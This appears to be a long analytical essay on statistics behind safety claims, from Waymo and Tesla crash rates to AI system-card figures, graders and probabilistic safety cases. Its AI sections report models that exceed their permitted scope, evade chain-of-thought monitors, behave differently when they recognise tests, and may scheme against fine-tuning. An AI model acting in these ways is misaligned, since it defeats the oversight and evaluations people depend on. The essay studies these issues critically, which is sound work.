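Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. Its three crashes with serious injury or death include any fatal ones, so it has counted at most three fatal crashes.

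| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even a record of no fatal crashes would fall just short of showing that Waymo's rate is below the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. But the national rate counts deaths and includes freeways. On surface streets in Waymo's cities, Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, so zero or one fatal crash would put the upper bound on Waymo's rate below the human rate.

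This benchmark may be too generous to Waymo. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and slow roads are probably less deadly. So the current mileage strongly supports a claim about injuries, but not yet a firm claim about deaths.

### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 showed that the problem gets much worse for rarer failures. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a long run without failure should tell someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate λ. If all values of λ seem equally plausible beforehand, then after a time t without failure the probability density for λ is te^(−λt). The chance of surviving a further time s is the average of e^(−λs) over that density:

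∫₀^∞ te^(−λt) × e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s)

If s equals t, the probability is one half. By this reasoning, 275 million miles without a death would justify only even odds that the next 275 million will also pass without one.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, considered flight-control software, for which the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to support that target, which would take a thousand copies running day and night more than 340 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected running several versions and multiplying their failure rates, because confirming that the versions fail independently would take just as much testing.

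It is practical to test a fleet against the human death rate only because people die on the roads fairly often. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in about 3.7 million hours, which a large fleet can drive in months.

Evidence from before the test can shorten it. If earlier evidence is worth m miles without a death, the fleet needs only 275 million minus m. Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But how many miles such a study is worth depends on how realistic the simulation is, and on whether an automated car's fatal crashes will resemble those of human drivers, since a set of human crashes can't include mistakes that only software makes.

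The fall in serious injuries is also evidence of a fall in deaths, if the two tend to fall together. That seems plausible for a car that doesn't speed and has no driver who could be drunk, but it is an assumption about the rarest crashes based on more common ones.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that almost all the confidence in aircraft software would have to come from evidence available before testing. A test of 10,000 hours without a failure supports a failure rate of about one in 3,300 hours, which is 300,000 times the target rate. An engineer who is confident of meeting the target after such a test must therefore have been nearly as confident before it.

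### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla publishes a similar-looking statistic for cars that use Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without it, and a US average of one per 702,000 miles. On its face, this makes driving with Autopilot about nine times safer than the US average.

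But Tesla requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the figure describes the driver and the software together. A crash that the driver prevents counts as a success. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and may avoid it in confusing traffic.

Road mix alone can produce a large difference in crash rates. Suppose that all cars have one crash per million miles on freeways and three on other roads, with or without the software. If freeways account for 90% of the miles driven with the software and 30% of the comparison group's miles, the rates are 1.2 and 2.4 crashes per million miles. The software appears to halve the crash rate even though it has no effect.

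Tesla counts a crash when an airbag or another active restraint deploys, while the national average comes from police-reported crashes, many of which don't set off an airbag. These two ways of counting give very different rates for human drivers in Waymo's cities. On Waymo's benchmark, an airbag deploys in a driver's own car about once per 940,000 miles, while on IIHS's, a driver is in a police-reported crash about once per 250,000 miles. Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and their owners are not typical drivers.

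Tesla argues that its sample covers billions of miles, counts crashes regardless of fault, and includes crashes in which the system switched off within five seconds of impact. Comparing these cars with other Teslas also removes much of the difference between cars and owners, but not the difference in roads. In late 2025, Tesla added a comparison for non-highway driving, which partly addresses the difference in roads.

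The transport researcher Noah Goodall found that most of Autopilot's apparent advantage in earlier figures disappeared after he adjusted for freeway driving. Tesla has also changed its past figures, which Goodall discusses in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023). Waymo, by contrast, publishes its mileage by location and a list of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can repeat its calculation with a benchmark they prefer.

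### When old miles count for new software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles include driving by every version of its software. The company argues that separating the miles by version would leave too little data for each, and that most of the miles are recent. Nearly four-fifths of them were driven after January 2025.

Miles driven on older software support a claim about a new version only if there is a reason to think the new version is no worse. This matters more for claims about deaths than for claims about injuries. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo, at its past rate, would have about three. If the whole fleet changed software, a week or two of driving could show whether it still had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months to collect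 the 275 million miles needed for a claim about deaths, so such a claim has to include miles from older versions.

Waymo relies partly on simulation before a release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company models what other road users would have done if the new software had been driving, and predicts collisions at each level of severity. This can justify using miles driven with earlier software as evidence about the new software, to the extent that the model of other people's behaviour is right.

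The Poisson calculation also assumes that crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, and software updates can violate both assumptions. Unlike one human driver's bad habit, a faulty update affects every car that installs it. A good record over many miles therefore can't rule out a rise in crashes after the next release.

Moving to new roads raises the same question as changing the software. Insurers often handle it with credibility weighting. They estimate risk in a new area by blending the fleet's own record with a general benchmark, and they give the record more weight as local miles accumulate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this method to automated cars, using Waymo's published mileage. IIHS cautions that its results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

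Waymo's published crash reductions cover only surface streets, but its taxis now use freeways too. In November 2026, California barred them from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. State officials said that three of the cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic.

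Days later, Waymo recalled its fleet because its cars had a problem with closed freeway lanes and did not always obey police officers' hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, though another report puts it at 3,871. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. If so, the problem could not have affected a crash rate, even one that included freeways.

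Injury statistics also leave out cases where a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's cars did this in Atlanta and Austin, and the company issued a software recall in December 2025. The statistics do include a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators are examining that crash.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A fix that worked should have nearly ended the incidents, however many miles the cars drove. The larger number of incidents after the fix doesn't prove that the software got worse, because the fleet was growing and probably drove more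 miles after the fix than before.

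## Percentages in frontier model system cards

Unlike Waymo, whose figures count crashes on public roads, the companies that build the largest language models mostly publish percentages from tests they ran before release. In system cards, they use these percentages to support conclusions such as "better aligned" or "low risk". To judge such a conclusion, a reader needs to know what the developer tested, who or what graded the results, and why the score should predict behaviour in real use.

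### Tracing the claims about GPT-5

*Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of Toulmin's scheme to the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025. The researchers first collected claims, which they defined as statements about what the system can or can't do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. In a typical example, the threat is that the model leaks personal information, and OpenAI responds by filtering the training data better and reports an improvement on earlier models.

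Two annotators, one with expertise in AI safety and one in machine learning, marked the claims. They then compared their findings with a third expert, a specialist in safety-critical systems, in about ten hours of meetings. The three agreed on 74 claims. Because OpenAI doesn't list the requirements that GPT-5 had to meet, they inferred the requirement each claim seemed to address and merged similar ones, which left 22.

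Support for these requirements was very uneven. Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned a single requirement, that GPT-5 have little or no dangerous chemical or biological capability. Only one claim supported the requirement that GPT-5 be fair, and its evidence was scores on BBQ, a public benchmark for social bias. OpenAI did not define fairness or explain why those scores would establish it, so the warrant was missing. For a requirement about users who become emotionally dependent on the model, Khuu and colleagues found only a plan for future research, which is not evidence of how the model behaves now.

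Even the best-supported requirement had weaker evidence for chemistry than for biology. OpenAI backed its conclusion about biology with three kinds of evidence that it did not provide for chemistry, where it relied on one assessment and its safeguards. Safeguards made up half of the evidence for the whole requirement, so a flaw in them would weaken both conclusions. Eight other requirements, including resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), shared the same seven claims, so the evidence for each is not independent of the evidence for the others.

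Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models. For example, it should hallucinate less often than they did, which a model can do while still hallucinating often.

The method counts claims without measuring their strength, and one good experiment can be worth more than 29 weak statements. Khuu and colleagues also worded the requirements themselves, and OpenAI might reject some of them. One requirement is that GPT-5 "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", although OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger. They studied only one card in depth and suggest interviewing the people who write such cards. They did publish the passage behind each claim, so others can check their interpretation.

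### Three figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and compared it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three of Astra's safety figures show how much a reader has to look for when judging such figures.

The first figure, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), concerns prompt injection, in which material that an agent reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to redirect it. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. The second is from OpenAI's launch announcement, which reports a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. The third is from a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

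The table lists what OpenAI states in the passage that reports each figure.

| | Resistance to prompt injection | Exceeding permitted scope | Flags on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for Astra | 99.79% | 0% | About half of Sol's |
| Unit | One query | One case | One flag |
| Sample size | Not given | Not given | Over 54,000 tasks, but no number of flags |
| Grader | Not given | Not given | Not given |
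| Production safeguards | Not given | Off | Not given |
| Attempts per case | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Error bars | Not given | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI describes its alignment tests further in the body of the card, but anyone who quotes only the summary figure omits that description. It reports some results more fully, such as those for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, where it gives 95% confidence intervals and states that it tested the model without the safeguards it uses in production.

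Prompt-injection failures fell from 3.77% of queries to 0.21%, a factor of 18. But OpenAI measured this with automated attacks from GPT-Red, and it also used GPT-Red's approach to train the model to resist attacks. Some of the gain may be specific to attacks like those in training. For the fixed jailbreak test, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It mentions no such precaution for the 99.79% prompt-injection result, although it also had an outside company, Gray Swan, run separate tests.

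The same percentage can also come from a different test. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the October launch of two related models, 鲍 writes that GPT-6 Luna also scored 99.79%, but for keeping to its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. On injections in outside material, the test on which Astra scored 99.79%, Luna scored 95.80%, so its failure rate was 20 times Astra's.

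The fall from 48% to 0% would be convincing even in a small test. If Astra exceeded its scope 48% of the time, it would have about a 2 in a million chance of staying within scope in all of 20 independent cases. The 0% is much less informative without a sample size, since the true rate could be as high as 13.9% after 20 cases without a violation, or 0.3% after 1,000.

In the announcement, OpenAI offers this result as one way to check its claim that users can trust Astra's judgement with more of their work. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a more cautious statement to it: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

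For the coding tasks, the missing number of flags matters more than the 54,000. If Sol received 10 flags and Astra 5, two equally safe models would differ by that much by chance about 30% of the time. If the counts were 1,000 and 500, chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

Measuring an error rate on real traffic requires a random sample of user requests, and most of OpenAI's tests aren't meant to provide one. Its "Production Benchmarks" use difficult real conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI warned that error rates on these benchmarks are "not representative of average production traffic".

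To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, a reader would also need to know how common the hard cases are. If a model fails on 5% of them and they make up 1 in 10,000 conversations, they account for 5 failures per million conversations, or 500 in 100 million. The 5% overstates the risk to a typical user, but a widely used model could still fail many times.

Choosing prompts for their difficulty can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of prompts, with half of those prompts in common. On a test built from the prompts that the older model failed, the older model would score 0% and the newer one 50%. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test has a milder form of this problem, because attackers designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI says so, and describes those models' lower scores as expected.

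A test can also change between releases. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted a public jailbreak test and removed the examples that all its models, including much older ones, consistently handled safely. If a model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the developer drops 800 easy ones, the failure rate rises from 2% to 10% with no change in the model. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that readers should not generally compare its scores with those in earlier cards.

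### From one attempt to many

A failure rate per attempt understates the risk from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634

or about 63%. The next table applies the same formula to other rates, including the two from the prompt-injection test and the 99.99% that Astra scored for keeping to its developer's instructions.

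| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (Sol, prompt injection) | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.21% (Astra, prompt injection) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.01% (Astra, developer's instructions) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

These figures are illustrations, because real attempts aren't independent. Suppose the 1% average comes from a test in which every attempt works in one scenario out of a hundred and no attempt works in the others. Someone who picks a scenario at random and tries it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, repeating the same kind of attempt is less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. Learning between attempts has the opposite effect, so the success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is not an upper limit on the rate for an attacker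 who adapts.

OpenAI addresses part of this problem with a second jailbreak test, in which automated attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns. It reports results for different numbers of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. These results are more useful than a single percentage because they show how quickly protection declines as attempts increase. The test still covers only attackers that OpenAI built, though OpenAI kept them out of Astra's training.

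### What an automated grader misses

A model that grades test responses can miss failures, just as the system that screened Pieces' summaries could. If the grading model misses one failure in five, a developer with 100 failures in 10,000 responses reports a failure rate of 0.8% instead of 1%.

Graders also flag harmless responses. If this one wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, it adds 99 false failures, and the reported rate becomes 1.79%. Someone who knows both error rates can recover the true one:

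true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here that is (0.0179 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 1%. The developer can estimate both error rates by having people grade a random sample of responses, including ones the grader passed.

If the grader missed one failure in five, the prompt-injection result would hardly change. The true failure rate would be about 0.26% instead of 0.21%, and the score would fall from 99.79% to 99.74%. If the grader missed nine failures in ten, the true failure rate would be 2.1%. A company that publishes a rate this low therefore needs to show that its grader catches most failures and doesn't miss the most harmful ones.

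Comparisons between models depend less on the grader if it misses the same share of each model's failures. That may not be true of the Codex flags, because OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the company's monitors read. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags while misbehaving just as often. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that its other alignment tests also favour Astra. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but the factor of two depends on how well the monitor works on each model.

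Developers may also examine a grader more closely after a disappointing result. When one version of GPT-5.2 scored lower than its predecessor on the jailbreak test, OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader. OpenAI may well be right, but a company that checks its grader only when scores fall will correct the mistakes that lower its scores but not those that raise them.

### Which version, with which safeguards

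SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's next flagship before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes opposite results from variants of the same model. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout.

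The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" was therefore almost entirely false for one configuration and true for the others. Testing only the complete product would have hidden the model's weakness, because the filters made up for it, while testing only the model without filters would have made the product look far more dangerous than it was. Readers need both results, each labeled with the configuration tested.

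Britain's AI Security Institute states clearly in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it disabled the cyber safeguards and that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged.

Anthropic gives two configurations of one model different product names. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the newer Fable 5.2 sends many flagged requests on these subjects to less capable models. A score for "Fable" on such requests may therefore partly reflect a different model's performance.

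Anthropic corrected figures in three sections of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that said "Mythos" instead of "Fable", two days after publishing it. OpenAI changed Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, 19 days after publication because it had set up the test incorrectly. A public change log is a good sign, but someone who copied a number in the first week may still be quoting the old one.

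xAI offers Grok 4.20 in two modes, one with a single agent and one with several. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) explains that the company ran its tests in single-agent mode unless stated otherwise. Applying those results to the other mode requires a reason to think that several agents working together are no less safe than one.

### How a score becomes "low risk"

Developers often draw a verbal conclusion from a score, and that inference can introduce more error than the score itself contains. xAI tested whether Grok 4 Fast would refuse to help with serious crimes. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model's safeguards "curtail a majority of the risk" and that the overall risk of malicious use and loss of control is low. Any reduction above 50% is a majority. A refusal rate also doesn't measure the share of risk removed, because some requests could lead to more harm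 than others. If a model refuses 95 of 100 requests, the other five could still account for most of the danger.

Anthropic reached some of its conclusions by comparing models. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that an automated assessment had found a "low" level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. It inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. The next month, in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that it had judged Fable 5's alignment risk very low, and added that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed "no new concerning alignment properties".

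Each comparison is reasonable evidence, and Anthropic also tested the new models directly. But small differences can add up over a series of releases. If four models in a row each misbehave 10% more often than the one before, each is similar to its predecessor, but the last misbehaves 46% more often than the model that preceded all four. Comparing each release with a fixed reference or an absolute limit would reveal the trend.

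Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports changes in safety scores that are hard to interpret without a starting level. A 10% relative fall in unsafe answers could be a drop from 10% to 9% or from 0.1% to 0.09%, and a reader who took it for ten percentage points would greatly overestimate the improvement.

Google DeepMind is more open about uncertainty when it estimates how much harm misuse could cause. Its Gemini 3 Pro safety report describes the estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios as "highly uncertain" because the company has little historical or empirical data. The company uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention. Rough estimates are reasonable for that purpose, but they are a much weaker claim than a measured rate of harm.

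All these conclusions assume that a model behaves the same way in real use as in tests. That assumption has become harder to defend as models have become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of its tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%, however large the sample.

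*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that the two models' similar alignment scores therefore indicate that OpenAI is losing ground. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, since recognising a test doesn't always change behaviour, but it does weaken the case for treating equal scores as a sign of equal safety.

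### Complete reports and sound tests

Published results across the field often lack details, as these examples do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. (EvalCards is a separate proposal.) Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length or the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are.

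Both the developer and an outside party had reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none. Outside results of any kind were rare, since only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of all pairs in the collection.

These percentages describe the records that Reuel and colleagues gathered from leaderboards, testing software and contributors. Those sources may lack settings that developers published only in long PDFs, so the true gap could be smaller. The gap would still be a problem for anyone who sees a score only on a leaderboard.

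When several organisations had reported scores, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. This threshold does not account for chance. If a model has an 80% probability of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs will differ by more than five points about a third of the time. Some of the disagreements may therefore be due to chance, but this is hard to confirm because sample sizes and settings are missing.

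Reuel and colleagues also score how completely each benchmark's documentation covers a list of 28 items, such as its purpose and known limitations. The median was 10.7%. They caution that this score measures "adequacy not rigor". A developer could fill in every item for a test with ten prompts and an unreliable grader, and the result would still be almost worthless. Full reporting makes a bad test easier to detect, though. Auditors could refute the privacy claim of Backpropagation Clipping, for example, because its designers had released their code.

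In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations and designed a one-page summary to address gaps in that reporting. For the open model OLMo 2, they could record a safety score of 80.6 but no metric, so a reader of the summary can't tell what the score measures. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they recorded no safety evaluation. They also recommend that reports name any outside evaluator, link to the assessment of the exact version tested, and give readers a way to challenge a claim.

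For open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, the problem is more often that the safety section isn't based on any test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card, and 75.2% had some safety-specific content. Much of that content warned generally that the model "may generate harmful content", without saying how anyone had tested it or when it failed. More popular models did not have noticeably fuller safety documentation.

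### Why developers withhold details

Developers have good reasons to keep some material private. The questions and answers in a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could themselves help someone make one. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. Khuu and colleagues accept that a company may sometimes have legitimate reasons not to name the experts it consulted, but they criticise OpenAI for describing one group only as 12 independent PhD experts without explaining why it gave no more detail.

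They also compare confidential tests to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. The comparison shows why outsiders want access, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has cheated.

None of these reasons applies to most of the missing entries in the table for Astra. Publishing the number of prompts, the number of attempts, the grader's error rates and a confidence interval would reveal nothing about what the prompts contain. A developer can give a few outside testers access to the sensitive material, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, and let them publish their conclusions.

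### What California and the EU require

For years, developers published these documents only because they had promised to. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card, despite its commitments to governments. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the card was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still hadn't published it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the EU's threshold is 10²⁵ (Chae et al.). A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

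SB 53 also prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

The prohibition is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a misleading percentage about hallucinations or social bias would usually fall outside the prohibition. The law also doesn't require a sample size, an error bar or a description of the grader. A developer that publishes an accurate "0%" from a small test probably complies, unless leaving out these details makes the statement misleading. Advertising law covers more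 kinds of safety number and requires a company to hold evidence before it makes a claim.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter calls for evaluations that are reproducible and valid both inside and outside the test setting. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with its evaluation results and random samples of the inputs and outputs, which would let officials check the grading.

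Signatories only have to publish a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information from it. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could enforce the underlying obligations from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

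## Putting a probability on a safety case

System cards often don't explain how a set of test scores supports a conclusion such as "low risk". A safety case sets out the argument from evidence to conclusion step by step, so that a regulator or an executive can examine each step before deciding whether to release a model. Few such arguments are certain, so the decision-maker also needs to know how far to trust them. Some researchers have tried to express that trust as a probability.

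### What "95% confident" can mean

If a developer says it is "95% confident that the system is safe", the figure might be the confidence level of a bound calculated from a test, which describes how reliable the statistical method is. The developer might instead mean that the system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Or the developer's engineers might have read the whole safety case and be willing to bet at 19 to 1 that its conclusion is true. In that case the figure is a degree of belief, and two careful engineers with the same documents can have different ones.

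Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare the last meaning to a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun have been wrong 1 time in 20. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are, not how sunny tomorrow will be. A forecaster has a long record, but developers have written few safety cases for large models, and nobody knows how often such cases reach true conclusions.

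A probability of failure and a degree of belief can appear in the same calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give this formula for the overall risk R:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

The overall risk is P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂, where P is the degree of belief that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose an argument concludes that the yearly chance of a disaster is one in a million. The engineers are 95% sure of the argument, and think the chance would be 1 in 1,000 if it were wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 20,000, or 50 times the figure in the safety case. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 5% doubt, so a test that lowered the one-in-a-million figure would barely change the total.

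### An argument that a model cannot help cyber attackers

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Barrett and colleagues applied it to a template for an "inability" argument, which concludes that a model is safe because it isn't capable of serious harm. The top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It has two sub-claims:

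- The system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

A developer can support the first sub-claim by testing the model on hacking tasks. It can't test the model on attacks nobody has thought of yet, so for the second it relies on watching for new attacks after release and shutting the model down if one appears. In the example Barrett and colleagues invented, the developer detects any novel attack within one day, revises the safety case within five more, and takes the model offline within another day. A further claim is that no AI-enabled novel attack will do more than $1 billion of damage in those seven days, because no past attack has.

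Each stage has its own evidence and warrant. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the warrant is that the test resembled a real emergency. Another warrant, that the stages follow one another without delay, connects them. Writing this warrant down lets a reviewer ask what happens if the revision starts two days late.

The argument is still weaker than the claim it supports. It would hold even if an attack lasted a week and caused up to $1 billion in damage, which few people would call "no risk".

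In Assurance 2.0, assessors also consider how much each piece of evidence changes their belief. An assessor who was 94% sure of a claim before a test and 95% sure afterwards has learned little from the test, even though 95% is high. When a test is meant to show that a model lacks a capability, the change in belief depends heavily on how often a capable model would fail. If an incapable model always fails and a capable one fails half the time, perhaps because the testers wrote poor prompts, then a failure raises an undecided assessor's confidence that the model is incapable only from 50% to 67%.

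### The search for defeaters

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It can be evidence that a claim is false, a flaw in the evidence for the claim, or a reason sound evidence doesn't support the claim. Barrett and colleagues raise a defeater of the first kind against the detection stage: attackers have sometimes used new methods for many weeks before anyone noticed. They also question whether the shutdown test predicts anything, since executives under pressure to keep a product online may not follow the procedure.

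Until the engineers resolve a defeater, Assurance 2.0 treats the claim it affects, and every claim above it, as unsupported. They can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept what remains as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. The last option is difficult in the cyber case, because accepting a doubt about detecting novel attacks requires estimating the harm from attacks that nobody can yet describe.

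Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can find all the defeaters themselves, because people who want to release a product tend to look for evidence that it is safe. They recommend outside reviewers whose job is to find flaws in the argument. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One of the reviewers said this was partly because the review team was not strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

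### Probabilities from fifty copies of one model

To calculate confidence in the top claim, an assessor needs a starting probability for each claim that depends directly on evidence. Some of these claims are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. Barrett and colleagues estimated such probabilities with the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own.

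They had no access to human experts, so they used fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned each a role such as economist or futurist. The copies gave estimates for up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates converged. The final average gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed least.

The researchers first tried the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events occur. The panel also gave fewer extreme probabilities than the humans, which is a drawback for a safety case that requires probabilities above 99%.

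They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the possibility that models scheme to resist fine-tuning, was 19%. Over ten repeats, each estimate typically varied by only four to seven percentage points.

Barrett and colleagues regard this consistency as a strength, and it lets outsiders reproduce the numbers. But a biased panel can be just as consistent. Fifty copies of one model share the same training, so they may resemble one expert answering fifty times, and the weighting gives more weight to copies that stick to a wrong answer. The narrow range of the seven estimates might also mean the model gives an estimate of about two-thirds for any objection that sounds plausible. Including some objections that specialists consider weak would have tested this.

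### How small doubts add up

Suppose a safety case has ten necessary steps and an assessor believes each one at 95%. If the doubts are independent, the belief that all ten steps hold is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. Without that assumption, the assessor can use the Fréchet bounds, as for a chain of agents. The ten doubts of 5% add up to 50%, so the belief that every step holds is at least 50% and at most 95%. To guarantee 95% for the whole argument without assuming independence, the assessor would need to believe each step at 99.5%.

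None of these figures is the probability that the system is safe. If a step fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true.

Barrett and colleagues tried both calculations on the seven-day shutdown argument, with probabilities they made up for illustration.

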